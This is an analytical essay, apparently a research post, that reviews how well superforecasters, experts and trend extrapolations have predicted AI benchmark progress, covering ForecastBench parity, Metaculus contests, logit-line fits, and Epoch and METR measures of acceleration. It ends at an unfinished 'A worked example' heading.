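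## Forecasting when AI would match the best human forecasters

LEAP has also asked its panellists when AI will outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July 2026, the institute thought several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters.

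### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, the institute gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Half are market questions, taken from betting and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. One was whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program writes from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger write in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the overall score is the average of a system's scores on the two halves.

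The human baseline dates from July 2024. Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days to work on 200 questions. Each started alone with 20 questions chosen at random. About halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, eight people answered each question. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.122 for the best AI model and 0.121 for the public.

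Today's AI systems answer different questions, which may be easier or harder, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it measures difficulty by how well the market price itself did:

adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market price's Brier score.

A negative number means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model to separate each question's difficulty from each forecaster's skill.

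In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. The best AI score was improving by about 0.016 a year. If that rate continued, the best AI score would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

### What the early dates meant

All three LEAP medians were later than the institute's projection, which had been public for four months when the survey results came out. The superforecasters' median, 2028, was at the edge of the projection's interval, and the other two were well outside it. As with METR's eight-hour mark, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did.

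The institute's summary called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the summary omitted an important passage from the full report. In that passage, many respondents said AI does well on questions with plenty of data but struggles with geopolitics, where data is scarce. Others said the old human baseline, the many data-heavy questions and AI systems' repeated attempts all favour AI. One respondent reasoned that if enough systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

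The summary did mention that people disagree about the milestone's significance, but Good Judgment is right that the reasons matter. Someone who expects AI to win early because the test favours it is making a sensible forecast of the test result, but isn't predicting that AI will soon have better judgement. Other superforecasters thought the bar was high, and one expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard" for AI.

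### Parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them.

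The institute tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear 41% of the time. The highest-ranked system has the highest p-value, which suggests that all four were slightly behind the superforecasters.

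A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a real difference can go undetected in a small sample. The institute notes a large overlap between the systems' confidence intervals and the superforecasters', and reads the results as a tie rather than a win for AI. It also warns that the scores may change as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time.

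LEAP asked when AI would beat the baseline, so matching it doesn't settle the question, which appears to still be open. But the experts' date of 2030 seems very unlikely to be right, because AI would have to stay level with a fixed score for more than three years without passing it.

AI was further ahead on each half of the test than on the whole. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which the institute said was a first. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Such early leads don't always last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one remained above them by mid-April.

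### A human score frozen in 2024

Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* that AI systems, which keep improving, had caught up with human performance from two years earlier. It also argued that the 2024 exercise did not show superforecasters at their best, because they worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it is right about the format. Its smallest commissions normally use at least 16 people per question, twice the average in the exercise, and let them update as news comes in. The exercise did include a group stage, though, so participants weren't entirely alone.

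Developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024. On the other hand, a reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. This was a good objection at the time, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

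The result also depends on the adjustment for question difficulty, because the AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market scores from the published data.

| | Adjusted market score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.017 | −0.035 to −0.002 |
| Cassi's system | −0.022 | −0.040 to −0.006 |

Both did better than the market. The gap between them is 0.005, less than half its standard error, so it is almost no evidence of which is better.

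More AI forecasts can't fix this, because much of the uncertainty is in the superforecasters' score, which is based on only 57 resolved market questions. Even if we knew an AI system's true score exactly, the system would have to lead by about 0.014, three times Cassi's lead, to be significantly better on this half of the test at the usual 5% level (one-sided).

The adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some kinds of question and the superforecasters had received more of those. Dominus found that forecasters' results relative to the market depend on how uncertain the market is, but correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their score by only 0.0006, in their favour. The adjustment also assumes that market prices are as hard to beat now as they were in 2024. If prices have become more accurate, today's AI systems face a harder task than the superforecasters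 did.

Scores from different dates aren't directly comparable either. Since March 2026, the institute has reported results on the Brier Index,

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score)),

where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives 50. (The institute first adds a constant to the adjusted scores so that they are positive.) The superforecasters' market score on this index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The constant had risen because the questions in the pool had become harder on average. In April the best AI system was at 75.8. Anyone who compared that with the superforecasters' August figure would wrongly conclude that AI had already been ahead in the spring.

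### What access to the market price is worth

AI systems on the main leaderboard can see the market price for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that some models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't say whether the leading systems were also copying prices.

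Ordinary models forecast much better when they are given the price. Dominus compared the institute's own test runs with and without it. The models' median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. A program that submitted the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, which is higher than either median.

Copying the market price can't explain the top scores, however. In August, Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, while submitting the newest price would have scored only 72.3. The price shown to AI systems is ten days old by the deadline, though a system could look up a newer one. The superforecasters also had the price, and some used it; one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

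Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better than the market price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus considers the uncorrected test fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That reason is convincing for the superforecasters, who were in the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of the leaderboard. The best of hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good, so the system's true accuracy is probably somewhat lower than its score suggests.

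Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. The AI's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. But this comparison covers one AI system and one type of event, so it is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

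### Live contests

In a live contest, people and AI systems answer the same questions at about the same time, so there is no old baseline and no need to adjust for difficulty. A live contest also avoids a problem with backtests, which test a system on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such tests, covers one in which an AI system narrowly beat the superforecasters' median on two resolved ForecastBench rounds, 0.108 to 0.111. The reviewers doubted that this and similar results proved parity. In one of the other tests, the system's news searches may have found articles written after the event.

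Metaculus runs a regular contest, FutureEval, between ten of its Pro Forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It picks the bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, which removes the advantage of a lucky top score. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. On a question that resolves yes, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

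so a negative average means that the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the professionals typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for example 61% instead of 50%. A score of −1.25 means a difference of about 1%. Metaculus published the spring result in September 2026, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026). Two months earlier, Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as reporting that its professionals led every contest "by a large margin".

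The professionals' lead in spring was not statistically significant. Metaculus gives a 95% interval, based on 99 questions, that runs from the bots trailing by 4.9 points to leading by 2.4. In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller summer lead for the professionals (p = 0.935). The best individual forecasters were still people. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring, and in summer they took six, including the first four.

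AI did better in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone. The Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September an AI system won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth. The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on his bot, which beat those of four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them. De Neufville (2026), who works with the startup Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that its bot came third in the spring cup. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

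The cup is weaker evidence about the best human forecasters than FutureEval is, because its human entrants aren't necessarily among the best in the world. Its scoring also probably favors bots. It gives the most points to forecasts that stay closest to the truth for longest, and bots can update every forecast as soon as news arrives, which people don't have time to do.

Neither contest tests multi-year forecasts, like most of LEAP's, or conditional forecasts, like those in the biology study. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to the blog in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

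In July the institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with questions that ask for quantiles. New human forecasts would answer the objection that the baseline is frozen, although Good Judgment says that repeating the old format would "merely reset the clock". The institute needs about 50 days of results to score a new AI system reliably, so the autumn round may not give a useful comparison until winter. LEAP's question refers to the 2024 baseline, so if superforecasters do better this time, it could resolve in AI's favour while superforecasters are still ahead.

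## What the cases have in common, and whether a trend line would have done better

Most of the main forecasts were too low, but several were too high, and not all of the largest misses were in the forecasts made furthest ahead. In the table, "too low" means AI did better than the median forecast.

| Forecasters | Subject | Lead time | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | MATH and MMLU | 9–10 months | 37.6 and 10.4 points too low |
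| Hypermind crowd, 2021 | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 9–10 months | 3.8 points too high |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | MATH and MMLU | 11 months | 3.4 points too high and 4.4 too low |
| XPT, 2022 | Four AI outcomes | 2–3 years | Too low; results at the 80th to 98th percentile for superforecasters, 56th to 91st for experts |
| AI Digest respondents, winter 2024–25 | Five benchmarks | 1 year | From 20 points too low (Cybench) to 7 too high (SWE-bench Verified) |
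| Biology experts, winter 2024–25 | Virology test | Over 5 years | More than 5 years too late |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified | A few months | 10.5 points too high |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | FrontierMath | About 5 months | 9.7 points too low |
| LEAP experts, summer 2025 | AI help with a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | Over 2 years | Gave it 10%; it happened after 12 months |
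| Biosecurity panel, late 2025 | Novices succeeding in a laboratory with AI | Results not yet out | 21.8 points too high |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 1 year | At least 19 points too low |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | METR's 80% time horizon | 8 months | Still open; almost certainly too low |
| LEAP superforecasters, early 2026 | AI passing superforecasters on ForecastBench | About 2 years | Still open; AI about level by July 2026 |

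### Who did best, and on what

Todd concludes from the past 18 months that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

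Experts were closer than superforecasters on all four AI outcomes in the XPT, but not in the later cases. The two groups gave similar forecasts for FrontierMath. Superforecasters have been slightly closer on time horizons and ForecastBench, and were closer on the laboratory trial. All the cases fit a simpler pattern, in which the group that expected more from AI was closer when AI did well, and the group that expected less was closer in the laboratory trial, where AI helped little. Neither group has shown that it can tell beforehand whether AI will do well.

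Forecasts with shorter lead times were not reliably more accurate. The AI Digest respondents were mostly close over a full year, while Hypermind's forecasts, which looked less than a year ahead, and AI 2027's, which looked only a few months ahead, were further off. The forecasts for 2030 can't yet be compared fairly with these. They seem to have done worst, since AI reached two of the forecast levels about five years early. But a record score can only rise, so any 2030 forecast that has already failed must have been too low, and those that are too high can't be identified until 2030.

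Accuracy did not improve steadily over the years either. The forecasts that AI Digest collected for 2025 were much better than Hypermind's for 2022, but LEAP's were too low again. Most of the AI Digest respondents expected very fast progress, so their success may be due more to who answered than to what forecasters had learned.

The overestimates have less in common. On SWE-bench Verified, the top score was already well above 50% at the time of the forecasts, and the remaining problems were the hardest for models. Adversarial CIFAR-10 measures resistance to attack, and companies had less reason to compete on that than on ability. In the laboratory trial, a novice had to carry out the AI's advice by hand. With so few examples, these are only suggestions about where forecasters should be more cautious.

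### Whether the famous misses are typical

People remember the MATH forecast because it was so wrong. A less selective sample comes from a tournament of 111 AI questions, with prizes for accuracy, that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023, recording where each result fell in Metaculus's final forecast distribution. Across all 69, the results did not depart detectably from the even spread that an unbiased forecaster would produce.

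Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers, and these opposite errors had cancelled out. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, though that could be chance. The low benchmark forecasts therefore extend beyond a few famous cases that people picked out, and they don't come from a general tendency to underestimate everything connected with AI.

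Prieto doubts that all the other indicators are informative about AI. One was a ranking of supercomputers, some of which lacked the graphics chips that AI developers use. Another, the number of papers over six months, may depend mostly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards. With only 69 questions, his test for overall bias could detect only a large one, in which the share of results below some point in the distribution was off by at least about 16 percentage points.

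Prieto found that none of the tournament's biggest surprises was a near miss like Minerva's last-day record on MATH. When forecasters expected too much, they were usually far off. The result was more likely to fall below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would see four times as many results between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th.

Prieto also found no sign that forecasts were less accurate on questions that closed about two years before they resolved than on those that closed less than a year before. This is weak evidence that lead time doesn't matter, because if he measured lead time in days, his 95% interval includes a change of about 0.7 in the average score over a year, and the average score was only 0.70. (Higher log scores are better here, and a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the allowed range gets zero.) The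 average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, so forecasters found these questions harder than most or put less work into them.

Metaculus has published its own analysis of 152 resolved AI questions, including questions from the same tournament. On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's Brier score was 0.207, where lower is better and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. A version of the crowd forecast that gives more weight to people with good records, and then pushes the result towards 0% or 100%, scored 0.182. The crowd's advantage over always answering 50% is modest, but many of the questions were hard to predict, and Metaculus calculates that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time.

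The other 88 questions asked for a number or a date. Metaculus graded them by the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average Brier score over every question of the form "will the result be at most x?" The crowd scored 0.096, clearly better than the 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the range. But an even spread doesn't take even the current record into account. Metaculus did not compare the crowd with a trend line, which would have been a harder test.

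Overconfidence may be a wider problem than pessimism. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about programming contests, the intervals overlapped so little that no possible answer would fall within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected human-level AI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad. The AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals did much better, but they covered only one year.

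### Why forecasts were too low

Out-of-date information is the best-supported explanation, because anyone can compare the score a forecaster started from with the true record. Many XPT superforecasters seem not to have known about Minerva, and AI Digest gave its respondents starting figures that were too low for Cybench and for revenue. Epoch AI found from written explanations that some people with low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were reasoning from an outdated record of 55%, probably because AI Digest didn't update its reference figures until several weeks after the survey opened. But LEAP showed its panellists a recent record for FrontierMath, and they still expected too small a gain.

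Several forecasters also expected progress to fall back to an older, slower trend. Todd says he did, LEAP's panellists implied it in their forecasts of time horizons, and some people who gave low forecasts for FrontierMath wrote that the fastest progress was over. This view was reasonable at first, because METR's original suggestion that horizons had begun to grow faster in 2024 relied on only six data points. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* was written after METR's January 2026 update had confirmed the faster growth, but it still predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

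Another proposed cause is that people think in percentage points. Todd used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as equal to one from 10% to 12%, but he now treats it as equal to one from 10% to 20%. There is little evidence that other people made this mistake, because forecasters rarely explain what scale they have in mind.

Forecasters may have anchored on the current score, but this is hard to distinguish from good reasoning. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose from about 11% to 50% after o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%. Forecasters clearly relied on the current score, but a higher score was also a good reason to forecast higher, and the later group's forecasts were too high rather than too low. An organiser could test for anchoring by showing the current record to a random half of the respondents.

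On RE-Bench, Epoch AI found that people who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and some made only a naive guess. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on past rates of improvement, and the actual result was 1.13. Only a few dozen respondents explained their answers, but this is a hint that extrapolating from past scores helped.

Organisers also prefer new tests on which the best score so far is low, because a test near its maximum leaves little to forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A forecaster who knew only that would expect large gains on almost any test they chose, without any view about why the models were improving.

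### Straight lines and logit lines

The simplest alternative to a human forecast is to extend a line through past scores. The XPT's trend rule did well across questions on many subjects, but this approach has to be tested separately on benchmarks.

A straight line through percentages has an obvious defect, which is that it eventually passes 100%. The usual remedy is to convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit,

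logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)),

and draw the straight line through the logits. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 10% has −2.2 and 90% has 2.2. Converting back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) gives an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. Todd's comparison is therefore about right.

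There is also a theoretical reason to use logits. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly amounts to

logit(p) = a × (θ − b),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If ability grows steadily, the logit rises in a straight line. This holds for a single question, though. A benchmark that mixes easy problems with extremely hard ones will rise more gradually, because models solve the easy ones long before the hard ones.

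Take FrontierMath. The record was 2% in November 2024 and 40.7% in December 2025, 13 months later. A straight line rises by 38.7/13 = 2.98 points a month, so nine months later, in September 2026, it reaches

40.7 + 9 × 2.98 = 67.5%.

The logits of the two scores are −3.89 and −0.38, a rise of 0.27 a month. Nine more months bring the logit to

−0.38 + 9 × 0.27 = 2.06,

which converts back to 89%. The actual record in September 2026 was 94%, so the logit line seems to win easily.

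But this choice uses hindsight, because nobody knew the starting score when LEAP's experts made their forecasts. The table repeats the exercise with the scores available in April and August 2025, and adds MATH, for which Steinhardt forecast the June 2023 record.

| Scores used | Target | Straight line | Logit line | People's median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH: 6.9% (March 2021), 50.3% (June 2022) | June 2023 | 85% | 89% | 73% | 69.6% |
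| FrontierMath: 2% (November 2024), 19% (April 2025) | December 2025 | 46% | 92% | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath: 2% (November 2024), 29% (August 2025) | December 2025 | 41% | 61% | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath: 2% (November 2024), 40.7% (December 2025) | September 2026 | 67.5% | 89% | – | 94% on the corrected test |

A straight line through the scores that LEAP's experts had would have been about 5 points too high, while the experts were 10 points too low. The logit line would have been 51 points too high. On MATH, Steinhardt beat both lines because he assumed that progress would slow to 60% of its earlier pace. Anyone who had committed in advance to using the same line every time would have had at least one very bad miss.

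The logit line is also sensitive to errors in low scores. If the first FrontierMath score had been 4% instead of 2%, the logit forecast from April 2025 would have dropped from 92% to 79%, while the straight-line forecast would have dropped only from 46% to 43%. On a test with 300 problems, the difference between 2% and 4% is six correct answers.

The last row is hard to interpret because the test changed. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* labels its August 2025 scores with a February 2025 version of the problems, so the 2% from November 2024 comes from an earlier version. The 94% comes from the version that Epoch corrected in June 2026. Before that correction, faulty problems may have capped scores at 57% to 67%, well below the logit line's 89%.

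One could instead divide the earlier scores by those possible maximums before drawing the lines. The logit line then gives 96% to 98% for September 2026, slightly too high instead of slightly too low, and the straight line goes above 100%. That favours the logit line, but in December 2025 nobody knew that so many of the problems were faulty.

Thinking in percentage points can't be the whole explanation for LEAP's forecasts, because the experts also expected a slowdown when progress is measured in logits. Their medians rise from the 19% they were shown to 31% at the end of 2025, 55% at the end of 2027 and 75% at the end of 2030. That is about 17 percentage points a year, then 12, then 7. In logits, it is about 0.9 a year, then 0.5, then 0.3.

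### Published extrapolations

Researchers have tested more careful versions of the same idea. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), David Owen examined in a 2024 study how scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, relate to the computing power used in training. He could predict overall performance but not performance on individual tasks. This is a reason to prefer forecasts of averages over many benchmarks to forecasts of a single one.

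To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line relating a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-curve relating that rating to the score on a particular benchmark. The rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising after scores on any single test have levelled off near the top, and data from many models help estimate the line.

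To check the method, they fitted it to older models and predicted the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The typical error (root mean square) for the best models was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. Replacing the ratings with a general factor calculated from other benchmarks reduced the error slightly, to 8.2 points. Some test periods were as short as two months, so these errors are little guide to the accuracy of forecasts for a year or more ahead.

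In February 2025 they published predictions for January 2026 on three benchmarks that the AI Digest survey also covered. For the first two, they assumed that developers would work hard to get the best results from their models.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | AI Digest median | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
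| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The curve was slightly closer than the survey's respondents on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and made the same kind of mistake as they did on each. On RE-Bench it was much worse. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because they had only METR's scores and METR had not tried hard to get the best out of the models. They also warned that nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before they answer. Unlike the fitted curve, human forecasters could allow for o3.

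The forecasters were suitably uncertain about RE-Bench. They expected AI to match the human experts' score of 1 in about December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 1.13. The release came about a year before their best guess but still inside the interval, as should be expected with an interval almost eight years long.

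Fitting a different curve to the same data can produce the opposite forecast. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted S-curves to METR's time horizons, with one component for base models and another for reasoning. It concluded that growth from base models had passed its fastest point in November 2024, that growth from reasoning soon would too, and that progress would then level off without another breakthrough.

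The weakness of such a forecast is that early data say almost nothing about where an S-curve will level off. Write the curve as

H(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m the date of fastest growth and k the growth rate. Well before m, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, and the curve is nearly L × e^(−km) × e^(kt), an ordinary exponential. A higher ceiling with a later midpoint then fits the data equally well. METR's longest 50% time horizon rose from just under five hours in January 2026 to about 16 hours in May, with no sign of a plateau. The forecast allowed for breakthroughs, so its defenders could say that one had occurred, but without a definition of a breakthrough decided beforehand, hardly any result could count against it.

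In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve. It fitted each to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It used four measures of ability: METR's 50% time horizon, Epoch's general index, an index of mathematics tests, and one based on a programming test called WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several curves with continuous acceleration did nearly as well, so the comparison did not establish how fast progress was speeding up. The two-line method benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had to know that reasoning models were about to start a new line.

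### Measuring the pace directly

Past scores can also show whether AI is improving faster than before, without any forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index is suited to this because newer, harder tests take over when older ones saturate. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller speedup, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

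*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method on a different scale and also dates the change to April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 a year. That is a 1.95-fold increase, just under the paper's twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* divides the models by type instead of date, and gives growth of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 for other models.

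The size of the speed-up depends partly on a slow period just before it. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, the best model of April 2024 scored only 127.3, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 by November 2025. Epoch's estimates for the early models are also very uncertain, with a range of 115 to 133 for GPT-4, and Epoch advises caution about anything before 2023.

The speed-up may not extend to all abilities. Epoch found it on its general index and on the two measures centred on mathematics and programming, but not on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a change there. But answers in mathematics and programming are unusually easy to check, so progress on other tasks may have sped up less.

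Faster progress since 2024 helps explain why people who relied on the older trend made forecasts that were too low in 2025 and 2026. It can't explain Hypermind's misses, which happened two years before the speed-up began.

METR reports another acceleration since then, at one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is based on 11 weeks that METR staff spent examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main measurement was that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as the comparison period, and almost all of it came after the speed-up that Epoch had found,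 so Anthropic seems to have nearly doubled a pace that was already fast.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses of the benchmark data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.

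The public evidence for a doubling is weaker. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, followed by growth at the old rate. Including internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The top score on Epoch's public index rose from 154 in January to 161 in August, no faster than in 2025. Outsiders can't check the internal evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that an Anthropic co-founder agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check.

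METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's guess that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which METR considers very uncertain. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, since speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

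Even a detailed model built by people who expected fast progress had not predicted this. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's figures to mean that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. If METR's guess about AI's share is too high, the model did better than this comparison suggests.

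## What a beaten forecast shows and what it does not

When AI beats a forecast, it has scored higher, or reached a score earlier, than a particular group of people expected. It may still not be improving fast, or faster than before. Suppose the record on a test has risen by 10 points a year for three years, and forecasters expect it to rise by 5 in the fourth. If it rises by 10 again, it beats the forecast even though progress has not sped up. If forecasters instead expected 30 points and the record rose by 25, the forecast would be too high even though the yearly gain had more than doubled.

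Whether AI beats a forecast is an unreliable sign of whether progress has sped up. Most LEAP panellists expected time horizons to return to doubling every seven months, so AI could beat their forecast by simply continuing at its pace since 2023. AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, even though Epoch's general index was rising about twice as fast in 2025 as before April 2024. Comparing growth rates in two periods, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does, is a more direct test.

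### Four explanations for the same result

AI may have improved faster than well-informed people had reason to expect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, argued that this had happened across the field, since AI had matched people on many new benchmarks much sooner than expected and many prominent claims about what AI couldn't do had quickly proved wrong. If this explanation is right, AI should also do well on very different tests and in work outside testing. Fast saturation alone is weaker evidence, because easy tests saturate quickly too.

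The forecasters may have been ill informed, like the XPT superforecasters who apparently hadn't heard about Minerva. If so, people who knew the current record should have come closer to the actual score.

A forecast may have been beaten because the test was easier or narrower than it looked. Readers often can't tell, because many developers don't check what their tests measure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

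Finally, the outcome may have depended on chance or the resolution rules. Minerva set its record on the day the question resolved, GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench Pro probably came from 15 problems, and ForecastBench compares today's AI with human forecasts from 2024.

### A worked example

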